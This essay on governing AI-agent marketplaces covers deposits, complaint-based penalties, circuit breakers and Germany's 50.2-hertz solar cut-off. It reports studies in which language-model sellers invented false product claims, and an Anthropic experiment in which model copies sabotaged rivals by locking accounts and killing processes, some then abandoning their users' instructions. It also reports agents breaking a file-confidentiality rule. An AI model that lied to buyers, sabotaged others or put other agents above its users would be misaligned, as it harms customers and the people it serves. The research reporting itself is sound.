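Staking can also lower the quality of honest work. Gatta and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that an honest agent never puts in more effort when the required deposit rises, and may put in less. Good work earns better ratings, which bring in more customers, but the agent must lock up more money for each one, which makes the extra business less profitable. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest deposit that prevents cheating. Paying interest on deposits reduces their cost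 to honest agents.

These are theoretical results, but the large fall in counterfeit sales when Lei and colleagues introduced deposits supports the basic idea.

### Penalising lies without knowing the truth

A platform often can't tell whether a seller has cheated. It may know that a buyer complained about a "waterproof" jacket, but not whether the jacket leaks. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues designed a penalty that depends only on complaints. They tested it in a simulated market where language models wrote product listings based on real catalogues.

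When the models had to compete for sales, 63% to 80% of the claims they added were false, even though they had been told to be honest. Six different wordings of that instruction all left a substantial share of false claims.

The penalty lowers a seller's rating by

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where D is the share of buyers who complain, τ is a level of complaints that the platform forgives, r is the seller's current reputation from 0 to 1, and c and λ set the severity. In the experiment, about 5% of satisfied buyers complained by mistake and τ was 7.5%, so a typical honest seller lost nothing. If 17.5% of buyers complained, the penalty applied to the extra 10 percentage points.

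With λ at 3.6, the same excess cost a seller with a perfect reputation 4.6 times as much as one with a reputation of zero. The cost is higher for trusted sellers because buyers check their claims less carefully, so each lie produces fewer complaints. The platform has to assume how strong this effect is, since it can't see which buyers were misled.

Honest sellers kept 100% of their sales under this penalty, compared with 89% to 96% under five alternatives, including a version of the same penalty that forgave no complaints. Buyers benefited because sellers with low ratings sold less.

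However, the penalty alone barely changed what the models wrote. They became more honest only when they also received a short note after each fall in their rating, suggesting that they reconsider what might have caused it. When the models kept this lesson in memory, the share of false claims fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two that lied most and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. Without the memory, they began lying again once their ratings recovered. A general note of the same length, sent at the same moments, had almost no effect. Explaining in every prompt how lies would reduce sales still left about half of the added claims false.

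This is a problem for deterrence, which assumes that agents connect a penalty with its cause. A platform can't add a note to an agent that someone else runs, although an owner who wants sales has a reason to add one. The four models, including Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 mini, are also well behind current models, which may make the connection without a note.

Sellers could try to lie rarely enough to stay below the complaint limit. When Yang and colleagues told the models to do this, the models misjudged how often they could lie and lost their good ratings. A seller that calculated perfectly would succeed, but would mislead only about 2% of buyers under the original conditions and 12.5% if mistaken complaints were four times as common. The penalty stops working when complaints about liars are no more frequent than mistaken ones. Yang and colleagues did not test sellers that collude or replace a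 badly rated account.

Models may respond differently even to an ideal incentive. In an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, no bidder can gain by misstating what the item is worth to it. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran 30 such auctions with each of two models. One model bid its true value every time, while the other did so in 3.3% of trials. The second model's bids were still close to its true value, and the item always went to the right bidder.

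### Penalties or better-behaved agents?

An alternative is to train agents to care about their effects on others. Such agents might behave well even when nobody could detect a violation.

Some of the best evidence that an agent's own disposition matters comes from an Anthropic experiment. Three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them deliberately and began sabotaging one another's work. They locked rivals' accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down competing processes.

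The agents faced no penalty, yet outcomes differed greatly between models. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, often with apologies and a request for a person to decide. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. However, some Mythos groups reached a truce only after one agent locked out the rest. In others, the agents held a contest between the languages and the losers abandoned their users' instructions, so cooperation with other agents can conflict with loyalty to users.

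A written rule can also work without penalties, although it didn't in the market-division study. In Abdullah X's experiment with confidential files, agents broke the rule in 46 of 384 episodes when they had no instructions about it, and in 27 when they had a brief one. They never attempted a violation when they had a detailed rule that specified which actions were forbidden and required them to ask for approval. Asking for approval earned them 9 points, compared with 10 for breaking the rule. The ban on dividing a market was harder to obey because a firm could drift into specialising by following its profits, and it stood to lose more by stopping.

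Training can also improve a market. In Agent Bazaar, a trained model helped both itself and untrained competitors survive. But an agent with good intentions may still not know what to do. In Abdullah X's test with shared computing capacity, telling four copies of GPT-4.1 Mini to maximise everyone's welfare instead of their own reduced efficiency from 0.997 to 0.825. Some apparently reasoned that they should request enough capacity for the whole group, and several did so at once. Charging agents more when the system was congested brought efficiency back to 0.968. Abdullah X noticed this pattern only after the main analysis and treats it as a hypothesis to test.

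Training has a further weakness on an open platform, because the operator doesn't choose the agents. If keeping to the rules loses a selling agent money, its owner may switch to a model that breaks them more readily. External penalties apply to every agent and protect well-behaved ones from losing business to cheats. The governance graph worked to some extent with every pairing of models, although none of the models had been specially trained for it.

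Penalties are weakest where detection is rare. If a platform detects only 2% of violations, a penalty must exceed 2,500 to deter a violation that gains 50, and that may be more than an agent owns. If the platform also penalises 2% of honest agents by mistake, no penalty can work, because cheating doesn't increase the chance of being punished. An operator in that position has to find better evidence, remove the opportunity to cheat, or admit only agents that have behaved well in tests where they could gain by cheating and seemed to be unobserved.

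## Who sets the limits, and what if the limits do harm?

Somebody has to set and enforce the deposits, thresholds and penalties that restrain a platform's agents. On a marketplace with one owner, the operator can do both, because it can refuse an action or close an account. A standards body can write a limit that many manufacturers build into their products, but it depends on network operators or lawmakers to make the limit compulsory. A regulator can bind every firm in its jurisdiction, though it usually sees less of the daily traffic than the firms do. When agents from many organisations interact on the open internet, there may be nobody with authority over all of them.

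### Guidance without numbers

The 2026 Singapore Consensus divides the work of keeping groups of agents stable between developers, who build the agents, and deployers, the organisations that use them. Developers should set rules for how agents delegate tasks and share context, and work out in advance how errors could spread, accumulate or reinforce themselves. Deployers should stay within those rules and test how the agents behave together, even if each agent has passed its own safety evaluation. Both groups share responsibility for system-wide controls and for tests across deployments that use the same models, tools or infrastructure.

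This guidance on stability sets no thresholds, and nobody enforces it. It also makes everyone jointly responsible for the hardest task, system-wide controls. Two companies whose agents share a server may each wait for the other to pay for a joint test, and both may be reluctant to reveal how their agents work.

Reid and colleagues, in their August 2026 report for the Australian government, look more closely at who could act. They use the term "destabilising dynamics" for cases where many agents respond to the same signal in the same way and together disrupt the environment they share. For example, suppose one energy supplier cuts its price slightly and many shopping agents switch to it at once. The supplier responds to the surge by raising its price, so the agents all move to the next cheapest supplier, which does the same.

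They suggest building two controls into the shared infrastructure, because no single buyer or seller could apply them. One is a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction. The other is a monitor that watches the whole population of agents and slows or pauses activity in stages when their actions become too closely correlated.

The delay gives people time to step in, but it could also do harm because agents act on older information, and late information made the computing pool oscillate. A delay is safer if agents have to confirm each decision against the current price before it takes effect.

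Reid and colleagues find that open environments lack the necessary institutions. Stock exchanges can halt trading and software registries can withdraw a faulty package, but nobody has the authority to coordinate such steps across platforms. An operator that triggered a wider halt might also have no legal protection against claims from the businesses it interrupted. An organisation can still limit how much its own agents spend and how quickly they act, treat every unfamiliar agent as potentially hostile, or stay out of open environments altogether. Reid and colleagues expect shared safeguards to be much cheaper to build now than after large numbers of agents depend on the infrastructure.

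### The Bank of England's questions

Financial regulators have not yet decided what limits AI agents need. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) describes a letter in which the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's view that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank said it would test whether AI agents might move as a herd and amplify sell-offs.

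Its deputy governor for financial stability said in a speech that June, *Agents of change*, that trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly (Breeden, 2026). Regulators would then have to ask whether the financial system can observe and contain the agents' combined behaviour, as well as whether each firm uses its models properly.

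The Bank is experimenting with simulations, alongside Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Breeden said this work could also examine whether agents' objectives should include public policy goals, and whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading if faulty models cause a crash.

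Breeden raised these as questions and did not propose a rule, but also warned that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a person can't realistically approve everything such agents do. Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, interpreted this as a possible shift by the Bank, which had insisted for years that existing rules were enough.

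Automatic cut-offs and market-wide halts both have a history, and it includes cases where the limit itself became the danger.

### Solar panels that would all switch off together

Europe's power grid runs at 50 hertz, or 50 cycles a second. The frequency rises when generators produce more than customers use, and falls when they produce less. From 2005–06, German rules required generators on the low-voltage network, including solar panels, to disconnect immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 hertz. Döring, of the consultancy Ecofys, notes that solar power was then a negligible part of Germany's supply.

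By 2012, Germany had about 31 gigawatts of solar capacity, and up to 14 gigawatts could have disconnected at once. The European grid could cope with a sudden loss of 3 gigawatts. A small surplus of power could therefore have caused a huge shortage even if every panel followed its rule.

The danger was easy to overlook because the rule almost never took effect. *Assessment of the System Security with Respect to Disconnection Rules* (2012), by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, explains that ordinary disturbances raised the frequency by only about 0.15 hertz. But in November 2006 the grid split into three parts, and the frequency in one of them rose above 50.2 hertz. Wind farms disconnected and reconnected without control, which brought some areas close to collapse. ENTSO-E judged that with the solar capacity of 2012, the same event would have caused a total blackout.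 The 2006 split happened late in the evening, so this prediction applies to a similar event in daylight.

Engineers replaced the single cut-off with two kinds of graduated response. Some inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, now reduce their output steadily as the frequency rises. Others still switch off completely, but different types do so at different frequencies. Suppose 14 gigawatts are running and the frequency rises from just below 50.2 hertz to 50.3:

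| Rule | Power lost |
|---|---|
| Every inverter switches off at 50.2 hertz | 14 gigawatts |
| Cut-offs are spread evenly between 50.2 and 51.2 hertz | 1.4 gigawatts |
| Every inverter cuts its output by 4% for each 0.1 hertz above 50.2 | 0.56 gigawatts |

Both graduated responses stay well below the 3-gigawatt limit, and they remove more power only if the frequency keeps rising. Staggered cut-offs work like the varied risk settings that reduced simultaneous selling in Kohli's simulation. Spain had already avoided the problem by staggering the cut-offs of its large renewable plants and letting small ones stay connected up to 51 hertz.

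Changing the rule for new panels was simple, but technicians had to visit most of the old ones. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), from the forum that writes Germany's technical rules for power networks, estimated that 315,000 systems needed changes, at a cost of €65–175 million. Döring later put the number at about 400,000. Technicians could convert at most 11,000 a month, so the work would take about three years. Electricity customers paid for the work through network charges and a levy. Owners who refused to cooperate could lose their guaranteed price for solar power. pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200,000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014) reports that the work was delayed because so many network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers had to work together.

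A similar low-frequency threshold also caused trouble. According to *Grid-related ancillary services*, from Germany's economics ministry (BMWi), 27 gigawatts of other generation would have shut down automatically if the frequency fell to 49.5 hertz, when the grid would already be short of power. About 21,000 more facilities needed new settings.

Part of the problem was that local network operators had developed many of the rules to manage their own low-voltage grids, but the risk fell on the whole continent. ENTSO-E complained that developments outside its responsibility were threatening the grid and that it had no effective means to control them.

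### A halt that traders may have raced to beat

A stock-market circuit breaker pauses trading when prices move too far, to give people time to think. China introduced one for its whole market on 1 January 2016, after a crash the previous summer. If the CSI 300 share index rose or fell by 5%, trading stopped for 15 minutes. At 7%, the market closed for the day.

Both limits took effect on the first trading day, 4 January. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, reports that the index reached the 5% limit at 1:12 p.m. that day and the 7% limit at 1:33 p.m., less than seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it reached 5% at 9:42 a.m. and 7% at 9:58 a.m., about a minute after the pause ended.

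Between the two crashes, the regulator defended the rule and said the market needed time to adapt, as Shine's *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated markets plunge* reports. It suspended the breaker after four trading days. In Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), the regulator's spokesman said that the breaker was not the main reason for the slump, but that its negative effect outweighed its positive one.

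Critics blamed a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell before a halt and so help to cause it. Suppose a fund needs to raise cash by this evening. If it sells gradually, it gets a price 1% better than if it sells everything now. But if the market closes first, the fund has to wait overnight, which costs it 4%. When the chance of closure is h, selling gradually is better only if

(1 − h) × 1 > h × 4,

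which means that h must be below 20%. As the index approaches the limit, h rises above 20% and the fund sells at once. Other funds do the same, which pushes the index closer to the limit.

Jian and colleagues looked for this in second-by-second prices of Chinese index futures. As the index fell towards a limit, sudden price jumps became more likely, which did not happen in a comparison period without a breaker. Demand for immediate trades also rose, but the supply of offers to meet it did not. However, ordinary volatility and the chance of a further small fall stayed about the same. The breaker existed for only four days, so this evidence comes mostly from two crashes.

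Li (2019), in *Do circuit breakers impede trading behavior?*, disputes the magnet effect. Li found no tendency for the index to continue from 5% to 7% in minute-by-minute data from 2015. But China had no market-wide breaker that year, so traders had no halt to escape from. The test shows that Chinese prices did not normally accelerate between those levels, and is weak evidence about what happens when a closure is near.

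*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) also supports the effect. Its model predicts that volatility and trading rise sharply near a breaker, and the paper's market data matched this prediction. This seems to conflict with the steady volatility in China, but Jian and colleagues excluded price jumps from their volatility measure and counted them separately.

US markets halted four times in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, with much less controversy. The American rules left far more room between a pause and a closure:

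| | China, January 2016 | United States, March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Price moves that count | Rises and falls | Falls only |
| 15-minute pause | 5% | 7%, and again at 13% |
| Closure for the day | 7% | 20% |
| Gap between first pause and closure | 2 percentage points | 13 percentage points |
| What happened | Two pauses and two closures in four days | Four pauses and no closures |

WFE, the stock exchanges' industry association, studied the US halts and found that traders tended to hold back just before them, the opposite of a magnet effect. Selling pressure also eased after trading resumed. Exchanges have an interest in finding that their own rules work, but the difference in design could plausibly explain the result. Sellers lose little by waiting out a 15-minute pause, while a closure can leave them stuck overnight. *An experimental study of circuit breakers* likewise found that compulsory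 closures led participants in laboratory markets to trade earlier.

The US results don't prove that the pauses were necessary, because nobody can observe how the same days would have gone without them. *2020 hindsight* (von Althann, Alessi and colleagues, 2020) reports that before these pauses, the market-wide breakers had halted trading only once, in 1997. MIT Sloan quotes Hui Chen, who worked on the 2024 model, asking whether it made sense to pause so often during a major shock to the real economy.

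*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds in theory that a halt triggered by volatility causes a weaker magnet effect than one triggered by a fixed price level.

### Limits that serve whoever sets them

An operator may define "integrity" to suit its revenue. Suppose a marketplace charges a 10% commission and forbids buyers and sellers to settle payments elsewhere. The ban lets the platform hold each payment until delivery, which protects buyers, but it also protects the commission. This mixed motive doesn't make the rule wrong. It is fairer to judge the rule by whether a narrower one would protect buyers equally well, such as one allowing payment through any approved service that holds the money until delivery. Outsiders can apply this test only if the operator publishes each condition and the harm it is supposed to prevent, and if an independent auditor can check whom the rule has stopped.

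Independence is hard to achieve because the people who understand a system best often profit from it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, asked the exchanges and the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body to study the March 2020 trading halts. Those organisations wrote the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group* (2021), with advisers from large firms such as BlackRock. But the SEC kept the final decision, and outside researchers could examine the trading data. Both of these checks are missing when an operator keeps its logs private and judges its own rules.

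Publishing a limit can also help agents to game it, so Reid and colleagues say that operators should hide the exact triggers of circuit breakers on shared resources. Chinese traders could rush to trade before a halt because they knew what would trigger it. Yet an operator could use a secret trigger to favour its own agents. One compromise is to publish the rule and the range of possible triggers, give the exact value to an auditor in advance, and reveal it after each use. A limit that tightens gradually needs less secrecy, because nobody gains much by acting just before it tightens.

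Thresholds that are the same for everyone can still favour established firms. A flat deposit of 5,000 is 1% of annual sales for a seller with sales of 500,000, but 50% for a newcomer with sales of 10,000. A deposit proportional to the money at risk avoids this. Reputation rules can have a similar effect. Reid and colleagues warn that agents with good standing attract more business and therefore more ratings, whatever their quality. An operator can reserve some capacity or visibility for newcomers and publish market shares so that others can see whether this works.

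Keeping the platform stable for everyone else may also leave some users worse off. For instance, the arbiter AURA steadied a radio cell, but traffic that needed short delays missed its target more often. An appeal process lets such users challenge the limit. Reid and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on arbitrators, standards of evidence and periods for cancelling large commitments, but point out that these remedies work only at human speed. The operator can postpone a disputed fine until the appeal is over, but suspending a capacity limit in the meantime could overload the platform.

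Competitors who agreed on a price floor like the one in Agent Bazaar's stabilizing prompts could break competition law. Agreements between rivals on minimum prices are generally illegal in the United States and the European Union, even if they aim to stop a ruinous price war, and having the platform organise the agreement doesn't necessarily make it legal. A platform can instead require each seller to hold enough cash to fulfil the orders it has accepted, which reduces the harm from bankruptcies without setting prices. If a market needs a price floor, a public authority is better placed to set it, because it can weigh the cost to buyers.

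### Limits that break down or grow old

A central arbiter can stop the whole platform when it fails. If every action needs its approval and it is unavailable 0.1% of the time, agents cannot act for almost nine hours a year. Two copies that failed independently would be down at the same time for only about half a minute a year. But copies of the same program often fail together, as all three of Amazon's address programs did in 2025. Allowances granted in advance protect shared capacity better, because agents can keep working within their allowances during an outage.

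Limits can also become unsafe as the population changes. Germany's 50.2-hertz rule became dangerous because the number of solar panels grew while the rule stayed the same. An expiry date forces someone to review a rule. The US circuit breaker ran for years as a pilot, and a notice in the Federal Register (2020) records two extensions, to October 2019 and then to October 2020. The rule was still temporary when the March 2020 halts provided new evidence. The SEC made it permanent two years later, in an order published as *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022).

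Yearly renewal can become a formality, and a population of agents can change much faster than once a year. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes its tests alongside a handful of others and six months later competes with dozens. An operator can also tie reviews to a measure of risk. If Germany had required a review once panels with the same cut-off exceeded 3 gigawatts, the most the grid could safely lose, engineers would have had to reconsider the rule long before it covered 14 gigawatts.

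A trial in observation-only mode can reveal other faults before a limit does any harm. The operator runs the new rule on live events and records what it would have blocked, but blocks nothing. The record shows how often the rule would take effect, how many false alarms it would raise and which users it would burden.

Whoever sets a limit can answer some of the same questions with past data. BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies, reported that China's breaker would have suspended trading 20 times in the summer of 2015. Li counted 33 periods that year when the index was beyond a limit, and considered this rare because they made up about 3% of trading time. But even a brief dip past 7% would have closed the market for the rest of the day, so the share of time understates the disruption. Li notes that the exchanges had used the 2015 data to design and test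 the breaker, so they could have known how often it would trip.

Past data and observation-only trials can't show how people or agents will respond to a limit once it is enforced, because traders have no reason to rush to trade before a halt that can't happen. To find out, an operator can simulate agents that know about the rule, or apply it to a small part of the platform with a mild response such as a short delay. China's regulators formally announced their circuit breaker on 4 December 2015 and applied it to the whole market four weeks later.
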